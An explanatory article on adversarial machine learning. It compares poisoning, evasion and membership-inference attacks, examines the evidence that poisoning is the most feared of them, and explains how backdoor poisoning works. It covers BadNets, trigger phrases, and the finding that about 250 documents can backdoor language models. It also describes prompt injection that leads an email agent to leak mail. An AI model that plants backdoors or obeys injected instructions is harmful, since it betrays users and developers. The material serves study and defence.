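# Poisoning, evasion and membership inference: why training-time attacks are often ranked the most serious attacks on machine learning

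## The three kinds of attack and how they are compared

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Most attacks belong to one of three families. An attacker can corrupt the data a system learns from (poisoning), give a trained system misleading inputs (evasion), or query a trained system to find out what data it learned from (membership inference and related attacks). Researchers and security teams often rank poisoning as the most serious. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "serious" means and on which version of each attack they have in mind, because people use the same terms for different things.

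A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, an algorithm works through a set of examples and adjusts the weights until the function's outputs are close to the right answers. The developers then fix the weights and deploy the model, and people or other programs send it new inputs and act on its outputs. Some systems keep training after deployment. A spam filter, for example, may retrain every week on new mail. An attacker can target the collection of examples, the system that runs the training code, the storage or transfer of the weights, or the deployed model's inputs and outputs.

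### One spam filter, three attacks

SpamBayes, an open-source email filter, is simple enough to show all three. It learns from emails labelled "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail) and gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Leaving aside a smoothing step, the score of a word w is

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) the numbers of each that contain w. For a new message the filter combines the scores of the most telling words into one figure. By default it files the message as ham up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

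Poisoning means tampering with training so that the model learns what the attacker wants. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed how to do this to SpamBayes with nothing more than the ability to send email. One version of their attack message contained an entire English dictionary, 98,568 words. The victim labels it as spam, quite correctly, and the filter trains on it, after which every ordinary word looks a little more like spam. Rare words move furthest. Take a filter trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham emails, and a word that occurs in ten of the ham emails and one of the spam. Its score is 0.09. Add 101 dictionary emails and the score is 0.91. In the experiments 101 such messages, about 1% of a training set of 10,000, misfiled so much legitimate mail that most users would have had no reason to keep the filter. (The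 messages were enormous, though. At 2% of the emails they held six or seven times as many words as all the original mail, so "1%" makes the attack sound smaller than it was.)

Availability poisoning makes a model worse on everything. Targeted poisoning changes its answers on a few chosen inputs. For example, a contractor who wants a customer's spam filter to block a rival's bid could send the customer spam full of the rival's name, products and staff. When Nelson and colleagues tested this kind of attack, 300 messages changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the target emails, even though the attacker had guessed only 30% of the words in each target. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a particular trigger. A backdoored filter might work normally but let through any message containing a certain odd phrase. To plant one, an attacker would probably need training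 emails labelled as legitimate, which Nelson and colleagues deliberately ruled out.

In an evasion attack, the spammer leaves the filter unchanged and rewrites the message, adding innocent words or disguising suspicious ones, until the total drops below the threshold. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) mentions an early way to automate this. John Graham-Cumming trained a second filter on feedback from the first and used it to find words that got spam through. The altered message is called an adversarial example. In general, the attacker starts with an input x that the model h classifies correctly and looks for a small change r such that h(x + r) is the answer the attacker wants.

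In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as an email that a particular employee may have sent to a particular lawyer, and wants to know whether the spam filter was trained on it. The attacker submits the text and looks at the score, without altering the filter or anyone's mail. Models tend to give more confident scores to examples they were trained on than to similar ones they weren't, so an unusually confident "ham" is evidence that the email was in the training set. Membership alone can reveal something private. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease. Membership inference belongs to a wider family, training-data inference, which also includes reconstructing records,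 extracting memorised text and estimating facts about the training set as a whole.

### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) measure the security of any system against a threat model. This seems necessary, because the same spam filter may be secure against an outsider who can only send it mail but not against an employee who can read its word scores.

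An attacker usually wants to violate integrity (the system produces outputs that suit the attacker), availability (other people can no longer get reliable service from it) or privacy (it leaks information about its training data or its own workings). Older papers define these terms differently. Barreno and colleagues, who had intrusion detectors in mind, used "integrity" for attacks that let something harmful through and "availability" for attacks that caused so many false positives and false negatives that the system became useless. Anyone comparing papers across two decades has to check which definitions each paper uses.

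The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows the model's internals, to black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box attacks assume the attacker knows a lot, and researchers study them mainly to learn how bad the worst case is. Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by the attacker's capabilities, separating control over training data, model parameters, source code and test inputs from query access alone. They also record whether the attacker can choose the labels on training examples. An attacker who cannot must mount a "clean-label" attack. The SpamBayes attack is an example, since the attacker wrote the messages and the victim labelled them.

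In their usual forms the three attacks compare like this:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | When the attacker acts | Property violated | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Some training examples, or the weights, updates or training code | Before the model is finished, or between retrainings | Availability or integrity | Everyone who relies on the model, or the people its chosen errors affect |
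| Evasion | The input | Each time an input goes to the finished model | Integrity | Whoever relies on that output |
| Membership inference | Queries only | Any time after deployment | Privacy | The person whose record it is, who may never have used the model |

Some real attacks fit more than one category. A backdoor attacker needs control over training to plant the backdoor and over an input to trigger it. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), points out that poisoning can also be used to violate privacy. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which the attacker poisons the training data to make facts about it easier to infer later.

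### Data poisoning and model poisoning

"Poisoning" covers two training-time attacks that need very different access. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples, and the developer then runs the normal training code on them. In model poisoning, the attacker directly changes the weights or the updates that feed into them. Model poisoning is most common in federated learning, where many devices train on their own data and send a central server changes to the model instead of the data. An attacker who controls one of these devices can send any changes they like. Model poisoning also occurs in supply chains, where a developer builds on a model that somebody else made.

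The confusion is understandable because an attacker can plant the same backdoor with training examples or by editing the model's weights. Classifications also differ on where the border lies. Cinà and colleagues count it as data poisoning when a customer outsources all of its training to a firm that tampers with it. Papernot and colleagues put tampering with the learning algorithm in a separate class, "logic corruption", and consider anyone capable of it very hard to defend against.

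The distinction matters a great deal for a ranking. An experiment in which the attacker could edit the weights is weak evidence about what a stranger could do by posting text on the web, and a defence that filters out the stranger's text does not protect against a malicious supplier.

### What generative models changed

This scheme was developed for classifiers, which have a right answer that an attacker can push them away from. Chatbots and agents (language models that can browse, run code or send email) usually don't, so in the 2025 NIST taxonomy Vassilev and colleagues treat generative AI separately. They keep poisoning and membership inference but replace evasion with direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the model's own user, and indirect prompt injection, in which a third party places instructions in a web page, document or email that the model will read. They attribute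 the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, which allows text supplied as data to act as a command. They also add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the restrictions a developer has put on a model's output.

Prompt injection is the closest equivalent to evasion for language models, since both work through the input to a finished model and leave its weights unchanged. Prompt injection can do more harm, however, because an injected instruction can make an agent act, while an adversarial example typically gets the attacker one wrong answer. An email assistant might forward private messages to the attacker or send the malicious email to everyone in the contact list. The victim in such cases is often the model's own user.

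Many products built on language models look up documents in a store when a user asks a question. Researchers call planting a false document in that store "knowledge base poisoning", but the term is misleading because the attack involves no training. Vassilev and colleagues rightly classify it as indirect prompt injection.

### A short history

The theory is older than the attacks. In 1988 Kearns and Li showed that if an adversary can corrupt a share β of the training examples, an algorithm generally cannot reach an error rate of ε unless β is below ε/(1 + ε). For 90% accuracy, the limit is about 9% of the examples. Barreno and colleagues describe this as a result about errors in training data, which makes it a precursor to work on poisoning, though Vassilev and colleagues list it as an early instance of evasion. Evasion itself appeared in 2004, in studies of how to get spam past simple linear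 filters.

The 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues divided attacks into causative ones, which alter training by influencing the data, and exploratory ones, which leave training alone and probe the trained model. Poisoning is causative and evasion is exploratory. The scheme had no separate category for membership inference, although Barreno and colleagues noted that knowing a model's decision boundary might let an adversary infer confidential facts about the training set. They also analysed a simple detector that accepts any point inside a sphere, then re-centres the sphere on all the points it has accepted. An attacker who supplies all the new points needs at least N(e^D − 1) of them to move the sphere D radii, where N is the number of original training points. Moving it one radius takes at least about 1.7N points, and moving it three takes about 19N.

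That same year, *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, by Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, described what NIST's taxonomy lists as the first known poisoning attack. The attack targeted Polygraph, a program that wrote detection rules for computer worms by pooling suspicious network traffic and searching for byte strings the samples shared. The worm sends out a decoy with every copy of itself. The decoy lands in the same pool and shares made-up strings with its copy, but lacks the bytes the worm needs, so Polygraph builds its rules around the wrong strings. Polygraph's designers had reported that it could cope with 80% noise, but deliberate noise at 50%, one decoy per worm, was enough to stop it from reliably producing useful rules. By 2012, when Biggio and colleagues published *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, such attacks were called poisoning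 attacks.

Evasion then drew most of the field's attention. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues and another group led by Biggio independently used a model's own gradients, the directions in which its output changes fastest, to compute misleading inputs. Szegedy and colleagues found that highly accurate image-recognition networks failed on pictures with tiny alterations, and coined the term "adversarial examples". In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the computation to a single step.

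Membership inference was the last of the three attacks to reach machine learning, though Homer and colleagues had earlier done something similar with pooled genetic statistics. Shokri and colleagues, in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016, presented at a conference in 2017), needed only query access to the target model. Their attacker trains several "shadow" models on data resembling the target's, and so knows which records each one was trained on. The attacker labels the shadow models' outputs "in" or "out", trains a classifier on them, and then applies it to the target's outputs. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) later found that researchers who test only with neural-network attack classifiers can severely underestimate the risk, because simpler attacks exposed more in the same models.

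### Measures of seriousness

Barreno and colleagues sensibly suggested calculating risk from the probability of an attack and the damage it would do. Neither is easy to observe, so it helps to break them into things one can check.

Probability depends heavily on access, meaning what the attacker must control or know before starting. Anyone can send an email, but editing a model's weights is usually much harder. Damage depends first on reach, the number of outputs, users or downstream products that one successful attack affects. A dictionary attack disrupts filtering for the whole inbox, while a disguised spam message gets only one email through. If the same disguise works on every copy of the filter, though, its reach may be larger. Damage also depends on duration, which is how long the effect lasts without further effort from the attacker. A spammer who relies on evasion has to keep disguising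 messages, whereas a poisoned filter keeps making errors until somebody retrains it on clean mail.

Detectability is the chance that the defender notices the attack. Attacks with wider reach are often easier to detect, since availability poisoning usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures and a backdoor may not. Reversibility is whether the defender can undo the harm after noticing it. The owner of a spam filter can delete the attack emails and retrain, but an attacker who has learned that a patient was in a study will still know it. The availability of defences is whether some protection works with acceptable drawbacks. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change what a training procedure produces, caps the success of membership inference by definition, though it commonly reduces accuracy. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples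 with their correct labels to the training set, makes evasion harder with a similar loss of accuracy, but offers no comparable guarantee.

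## Where the claim that poisoning is worst comes from

The claim that companies regard poisoning as the worst attack on machine learning comes mainly from one set of interviews that Microsoft staff published in 2020. Researchers who ran a larger survey in 2022 said they had confirmed it. Both groups asked people what worried them but did not measure how much damage poisoning does or how often it happens. The 2020 interviews also covered so few organisations that the order of the top two answers could easily be chance.

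### The Microsoft interviews

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Sometimes one person held both roles. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and most worked in security-sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare, government and banking. The interviewers went through a list of eleven attacks and asked respondents to pick the one that would affect their organisation most.

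Poisoning got 10 votes. Model stealing (copying a model by querying it many times) got 6. Model inversion (working back from a model's outputs to its training data) and backdoored models got 4 each, membership inference 3 and adversarial examples 2. Nobody chose any of the other five, which included attacks on the supply chain and adversarial examples in the physical world.

These votes add up to 29, not 28. The paper's breakdown of organisations by industry also adds up to 29, while its breakdowns by size and by method of building models add up to 28. Perhaps one organisation was counted twice. The discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking.

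The size of the sample matters more. Poisoning got 10 votes and model stealing got 6. A fair coin tossed 16 times gives a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time. Poisoning got 10 votes to 2 for adversarial examples, and 12 tosses give a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. So the interviews are reasonable evidence that these organisations feared poisoning more than evasion, but almost no evidence that they feared it more than model stealing.

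The result also depends on how the attacks are grouped. Backdoors are usually a form of poisoning, and counting the two together gives training-time attacks 14 votes. Model stealing, model inversion and membership inference all extract something from a trained model, and together they got 13. Each respondent had only one vote, so the results don't distinguish an organisation that ranked poisoning just ahead of a privacy attack from one that worried only about poisoning.

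Kumar and colleagues suggested that poisoning had caught companies' attention because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to make offensive statements. One financial technology firm mentioned Tay when explaining its worries about bad recommendations. Just below the table of votes, they also wrote that organisations care most about attacks that could breach privacy. This is hard to reconcile with the votes, since model inversion and membership inference got only 7 between them. My guess is that the remark reflects what people talked about over a whole interview, while the votes reflect one forced choice.

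Few respondents were speaking from experience. Only 5 of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine learning systems at all. One security analyst called the subject futuristic and said that the organisation's main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware. The sample left out startups and came mostly from the United States and Europe. The list of attacks did not include prompt injection, and Kumar and colleagues thought that physical adversarial examples might have scored low because nobody they interviewed made things like cars or drones.

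### A larger survey with a question-order problem

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, put an anonymous questionnaire to 139 practitioners. They described each attack in two sentences, without naming it, and asked how relevant it was to the respondent's work, on a four-point scale from "irrelevant" to "very relevant". The two sets of results look like this:

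| Attack | Votes as top attack, 2020 interviews | Mean relevance, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 | 2.37 |
| Evasion (adversarial examples) | 2 | 1.99 |
| Backdoors | 4 | 1.76 |
| Membership inference | 3 | 1.71 |
| Model stealing | 6 | 1.71 |
| Model inversion | 4 | not asked |

Poisoning ranks first in both the interviews and the survey, but the other rankings mostly differ. Evasion was last of the six in the interviews and second in the survey, while model stealing fell from second to joint last.

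Grosse and colleagues compared the ratings in pairs with a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether one group's scores tend to be higher than another's. Poisoning scored clearly higher than backdoors, membership inference and model stealing. The p-value for poisoning against evasion was 0.05, which is borderline for a single test and weak for one of fifteen. No other pair of real attacks differed significantly; evasion against membership inference, for example, gave a p-value of 0.23.

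Even poisoning's lead may come from the order of the questions. Everyone was asked about poisoning first, then evasion, backdoors, a made-up threat to catch careless answers, membership inference and model stealing. Excluding the made-up threat, the average ratings never rise from one question to the next. The number of people who gave a written reason also fell, from 120 for poisoning to 103 for evasion, 90 for membership inference and 85 for model stealing. In the main text, Grosse and colleagues say they confirm the 2020 finding, but their appendix is a better guide. There they assume that poisoning scored higher because respondents got tired, though they allow that it might really be the most feared attack.

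The averages also include replies from people who gave no rating, some of whom may not have understood the description. The scores vary more than a four-point scale allows unless those replies counted as very low or negative numbers, so an attack could get a low average partly because it was hard to explain.

The start of the questionnaire gives better evidence for ranking poisoning above the other attacks, because respondents were not yet tired and had not read about any particular attack. When asked to name their most pressing security challenges, they mentioned poisoning 7 times, evasion 3 times and model stealing once. These counts favour poisoning but are very small. Respondents also mentioned privacy and data protection law 16 times, which fits the remark by Kumar and colleagues about privacy, and ordinary security problems such as access control 35 times.

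The ranking also depends on which kind of poisoning respondents had in mind. The survey described poisoning as altering training data to harm the model's performance, which is closest to availability poisoning. Backdoors, which are harder to notice, scored about the same as membership inference. The 15 respondents from IT security companies were an exception, giving backdoors and poisoning the same average score, 3.0. Respondents who had studied adversarial machine learning rated every real attack higher than the others did, and the gap between their ratings for poisoning and evasion was about half as wide.

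### Why respondents worried, or didn't

The written reasons are more informative than the averages. People who considered poisoning relevant most often cited their own application (10 replies). One, who used AI for security, thought tampering with training data was among the best ways to get past the system. Others mentioned worse performance, wrong decisions, financial loss or bias. People who considered it irrelevant mostly said outsiders couldn't get at their training data (14 replies). One trained models on clinical studies that the organisation ran itself. Eight doubted that anyone would bother to poison their data, and five relied on people to check the data.

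People gave similar answers about evasion. Eleven worried about performance, and four said the attack was easy to carry out. Among those who thought it irrelevant, 11 said an attacker couldn't reach the inputs, and 10 said it didn't apply to their work. Six of those who thought evasion relevant saw it as an ordinary model failure rather than a security problem. Another five seem to have misunderstood the question, since they justified their answers by referring to training data.

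Membership inference came joint last on average, but 21 people gave the same reason for concern about it, a data breach. No other reason came up as often for any attack. Those who dismissed it generally said that it didn't apply to their use of AI (10) or that their data wasn't sensitive (9).

### Worry, severity and frequency

Worry about an attack is some evidence that it is severe, because people who run a system know what would hurt them. The 2020 question, about which attack would affect the organisation most, is close to a question about severity, but it leaves out how likely the attack is. The 2022 question, about relevance, combines likelihood and damage, and respondents clearly weighed the two differently.

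Worry seems to be poor evidence of how often attacks happen. Grosse and colleagues found no significant relationship between having experienced a circumvention of an AI system and rating any of the attacks as relevant. Respondents who expected to be attacked rated poisoning and evasion higher, but that only links one worry to another. About 17% put the risk of an attack on their AI systems in the next year at high or very high, and half put it at low or very low.

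The survey also asked about actual incidents. Twenty-four people said they had experienced a circumvention, but only five described something that Grosse and colleagues could identify as an attack on machine learning. Three were evasion and two were poisoning. In one evasion case, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. The other two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. One poisoning report was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

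That leaves about one clear case of each. The remaining 19 reports were data breaches, ordinary computer crime such as hijacking machines to mine cryptocurrency, or too vague to classify. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, one more respondent described something like poisoning, in which a very common family of malware distorted a model's training, but attributed it to a badly configured filter. Five incidents are too few to show whether poisoning or evasion is more common. They do suggest that poisoning, contrary to what most people picture, can come from disgruntled staff with legitimate access.

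### How the claim grew

Later papers usually summarized the interviews in one sentence and stated the finding more strongly. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) called poisoning the "number one concern" and said companies were "significantly more afraid" of it than of other attacks. In a research paper, "significantly" suggests a statistical test, but Kumar and colleagues had not reported one.

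Schwarzschild and colleagues used fear of poisoning to motivate their paper, but their results gave reasons to be less afraid. They re-ran several well-known poisoning attacks on image classifiers and found that success depended heavily on the experimental set-up. When the victim's training included routine steps such as randomly flipping and cropping the images, one attack's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%. The results show that the fear went beyond the evidence on how well the attacks worked. They don't show that poisoning in general is weak, because these were particular attacks that relied on subtle changes to images.

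*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) also cited the interviews for the statement that poisoning is the most feared threat among companies that work with machine learning. This is a defensible summary of the votes, but a reader would not guess that it rests on ten votes, or that about two thirds of the votes went to something else.

The strongest version appeared in a government document, the January 2024 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks. NIST (2024) wrote that a Microsoft report had revealed that poisoning attacks "are considered to be the most critical vulnerability" of deployed machine learning systems. NIST was evidently referring to the 2020 interviews, but the respondents had been talking about their own organisations, not deployed systems in general. They had also been choosing the attack that would affect them most, which is a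 judgement about consequences. Calling something the most critical vulnerability suggests that somebody has examined the systems and found where they are weakest, but most of these organisations had not secured their systems or learned much about the attacks.

The claim is missing from the March 2025 edition, where Vassilev and colleagues write only that poisoning has "gained more attention in industry applications". In the next paragraph, they changed their description of poisoning attacks from "very powerful" to "powerful" and no longer call targeted and backdoor attacks "stealthier". These changes may be ordinary editing rather than a change of mind, but anyone citing NIST for the ranking now has to use a superseded edition. Vassilev and colleagues also decline to recommend in the 2025 edition how much risk an organisation should accept, because they say it depends on the context and the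 application.

### Lists that put poisoning lower, or don't rank it

The EU AI Act covers these attacks without ranking them. Article 15(5), on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, calls for measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The last category is broad enough to include membership inference, although the article doesn't use the term. Poisoning comes first in the list, but that may only reflect the order in which developers build a system. The article requires protection that suits the circumstances and the risks, which leaves the ranking to whoever assesses a particular system.

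The best-known list that does rank risks puts poisoning fifth. It is the "Top 10" for applications built on large language models, published by OWASP (2026), a non-profit security organisation. The newest edition, from August 2026, ranks prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs), supply chain risks, and data and model poisoning. Poisoning was fourth in 2025, but its fall is little evidence that it has become less serious. As the security company ReversingLabs points out, excessive agency rose from sixth to third, which pushed supply chain risks and poisoning down one place each.

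Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied on votes by practitioners. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the vote still carried 75% of the weight in 2026, but the other 25% came from 6,639 real incidents, taken from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. This makes it possible to see where practitioners' concerns differ from the recorded incidents.

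The vote and the incident counts differ most at the top of the list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners voted prompt injection first, but that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to block prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That explanation is plausible but convenient. If a low count can mean good defences, a low count for poisoning would not be reassuring either, and it could also be low because victims may never notice the attack.

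The gap was reversed for misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that people or programs act on. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident record. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes this as the widest gap in the list. Much misinformation involves no attacker, so this gap isn't direct evidence about poisoning. But it shows that hundreds of practitioners can misjudge how often something goes wrong, and their votes are the same kind of evidence as the ten votes in 2020.

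The OWASP list also isn't a simple reversal of the older ranking. It covers only applications that use language models, and many developers of those applications take a finished model from a supplier and never see its training data. Its categories also don't match the three families of attack. A tampered model from a supplier could fall under supply chain risks as well as poisoning, so training-time attacks are spread over fourth and fifth place. Sensitive information disclosure, in second place, is a much broader problem than membership inference, since it includes cases where users type in confidential data by accident and the system later reveals it.

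## The case for ranking training-time attacks first

The best argument for ranking poisoning as the most serious attack on machine learning is based on how training works. This argument is much stronger for backdoors than for availability poisoning. Surveys of practitioners are not enough to settle whether the ranking is right.

### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Training looks for the parameters with the lowest loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers. An attacker who can't touch the parameters may still be able to choose some of the examples that determine them. Cinà and colleagues write this as a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation nested inside another. In simplified notation, the attacker looks for the set of poisoned examples P that will

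maximise A(θ*(P)), where θ*(P) is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

D is the clean training data, θ is the model's parameters, L is the training loss, and A measures how well the finished model serves the attacker. The developer solves the inner problem by training the model. The attacker has to solve the outer problem in advance, by working out which parameters each possible P would lead to.

A model with one parameter is enough to show this. Suppose a monitoring system flags any reading that lies too far from the average of past readings. The average is the number θ with the smallest total squared distance to the data, so computing it is a small piece of training. Take 100 past readings with an average of 0, and let an attacker plant 5 more at 20. The average becomes

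(100 × 0 + 5 × 20) / 105 ≈ 0.95

The system now measures every reading from the wrong centre, so it misses some high readings it should flag and raises false alarms about low ones. In general, if n clean readings average 0, planting k readings at v moves the average to kv/(n + k), so an attacker with few examples can compensate by making them extreme. The same five readings planted at 200 would move the average to 9.5.

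If the system used the median instead, the attacker would gain almost nothing by making the readings more extreme. Five high readings move the median two or three places up the sorted list, however high they are. For bell-shaped data with a standard deviation of 1, that is a shift of about 0.06. So the damage depends on the learning rule as well as on the attacker.

Solving the outer problem for a neural network takes a lot of memory and computing time. Cinà and colleagues explain that the direct method inverts a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, so memory grows with the square of the number of parameters and computing time with the cube. A network with a million parameters, tiny by current standards, would need a matrix with a trillion entries. Attackers therefore approximate the solution or choose a goal that doesn't require solving the problem.

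### Availability and targeted poisoning

In availability poisoning, A is the model's error on ordinary inputs. This error is hard to increase because the clean training data consists of ordinary inputs with the right answers, which train the model to reduce it. The crudest method is to mislabel some of the training examples. Choosing them at random does much less damage than choosing them well, but finding the best choice is NP-hard, so in practice attackers have to use rules of thumb. In the clean-label availability attacks on deep networks that Cinà and colleagues reviewed, the attacker was assumed to be able to alter almost the whole training set. They consider it an open question whether such attacks can seriously damage deep networks in realistic conditions.

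A successful attack also tends to be noticed because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, the drop in accuracy is large. A dishonest contractor would have little use for it, since the customer would test the model and reject it. However, Cinà and colleagues mention attacks that instead slow a model down, raise its energy use or make it less fair, and a model attacked in any of these ways could still pass an accuracy test.

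In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to give wrong answers on chosen inputs and right answers on everything else. Someone who controls the training labels can do this easily by adding several mislabeled examples, so researchers have concentrated on clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned examples are correctly labeled.

One approach, feature collision, exploits the way a network turns an image into a list of features and then classifies those features. The attacker alters a picture of a parrot so slightly that it still looks like a parrot, but its features nearly match those of a particular photograph of a dog. A person correctly labels the picture "parrot". A model that trains on it may then put that region of feature space, including the dog photograph, in the parrot class.

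This works only if the victim leaves the feature-producing layers fixed and trains the final classifier. If training also updates those layers, the two images' features diverge and the attack fails. More recent methods choose poisoned examples that change the weights in the same direction as training on the target image with the wrong label would. These methods can work on networks trained from scratch, but Cinà and colleagues point out that researchers often designed and tested the attacks on the same image. The attack might fail on a second photograph of the same dog in different light.

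An attacker can also target a group of inputs that share some features. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this requires little knowledge of the model, and the number of poisoned examples needed is proportional to the size of the group. Control over a group seems more useful to a real attacker than control over one photograph.

### BadNets

With a backdoor, the attacker does not need to know the target input in advance, because they can add the trigger to any input later. Vassilev and colleagues credit Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) with the first backdoor poisoning attack, in *BadNets*. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays a contractor to train a network and then checks its accuracy on test data the contractor has never seen.

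The first experiments used handwritten digits, with a separate network trained for each of the 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. The trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner that was dark in all the clean images. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the triggered images failed to get the attacker's label.

Next they tried American traffic signs, using a picture about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger:

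| Trigger | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

They also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

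Gu and colleagues concluded that the backdoored networks would pass a validation test. This seems right for the yellow square and flower triggers if the customer checks only overall accuracy. But the network with the bomb trigger lost 12 percentage points of accuracy on speed-limit signs, and a customer who checked each type of sign separately would have had good reason to be suspicious. The contractor in these experiments also controlled the entire training procedure, and Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings for some of the digit attacks. The results are therefore better evidence about attacks by a dishonest supplier than about attacks by an outsider who can only slip examples into a data set.

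### Why backdoors are cheap

A simple spam filter shows why the clean data does so little to stop a backdoor. Give each email a score

score = w·x + v·t

where x records the ordinary words, w holds their weights, t is 1 if the email contains a certain odd phrase and 0 if it doesn't, and v is the phrase's weight. Positive scores mean spam. Nobody uses the phrase in normal mail, so t is 0 throughout the clean data. The training loss is then

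Σ_clean ℓ(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ_poison ℓ(w·xⱼ + v, ham)

where ℓ is the loss on one email. The weight v doesn't appear in the first sum. A million more clean emails would add a million terms, none of which involve v. Only the poisoned emails train it, and all of them push it towards "ham". If a typical spam email scores +3, the phrase gets it through once v falls below −3. Meanwhile v·t is 0 for every clean email, so the value of v makes no difference to the verdict on any of them.

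The poisoned emails affect w a little, because they contain ordinary spam words with a "ham" label. The effect fades as v grows, because v then accounts for these labels and little error remains to change w.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, worked out the extreme case, in which a single poisoned example lies entirely along a direction that the clean data never uses. They proved that for linear models the poisoned and clean versions then agree on every clean input. For one standard kind of linear classifier, whose training minimises

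½‖f‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y f·x)

the attack succeeds if the example's length r is more than 1/√C. Here f is the classifier's weights and C is a constant that sets how much each example's error counts. To see where the threshold comes from, let a be the weight along the unused direction. It appears in only two terms, ½a² and C · max(0, 1 − ar). Their sum is lowest when a is the smaller of Cr and 1/r, so the planted example gets a score of ar, the smaller of Cr² and 1. The number of clean examples doesn't enter into it, as long as C stays the same.

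If the clean data does use the trigger's direction, the attacker has to outweigh it, and the length of the planted example that guarantees success in Peinemann and colleagues' theorem grows with the size of the training set. They also extended the result to multi-layer networks under further assumptions, but did not study whether a defender would notice the planted example. An outlier filter should catch a single unusually large example that points in a direction nothing else uses.

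In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) define a learning problem's memorisation capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a model could give arbitrary labels without changing its answers on normal data. Backdoors use this capacity. Some natural learning problems have none, and Manoj and Blum showed that no backdoor meeting their definition is possible there. For problems that do have capacity, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does not depend on how many clean ones the developer adds. This fits Souly and colleagues' 2025 finding that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes.

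The spam filter already has a weight for the odd phrase, while a neural network has to learn to detect its trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, found that this learning makes the attack easier. They analysed a single neuron with a squared term, trained on two bell-shaped clusters of data. If π is the poisoned share of one class and α is the strength of the trigger, the attack's effect depends on πα² in a purely linear model and on πα⁴ in one that learns features. To keep the same effect after cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100, an attacker must make the trigger 10 times stronger against the linear model, but about 3.2 times stronger against the one that learns features. Experiments with neural networks on three standard image collections showed the same advantage for the attacker.

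Overall accuracy in their model changes only in proportion to π², which is one in ten thousand with 1% poison. The larger effect, in proportion to π, cancels out because one class gains about as much accuracy as the other loses. A developer who checks each class's accuracy separately has a better chance of noticing a change, as with the speed-limit signs in BadNets.

However, an attacker may have two reasons to use little poison. In the theoretical model of *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), poisoning a larger share of the training data always makes the trained model fit its ordinary task less well, and if the trigger is already strong, it can also weaken the model's response to the trigger.

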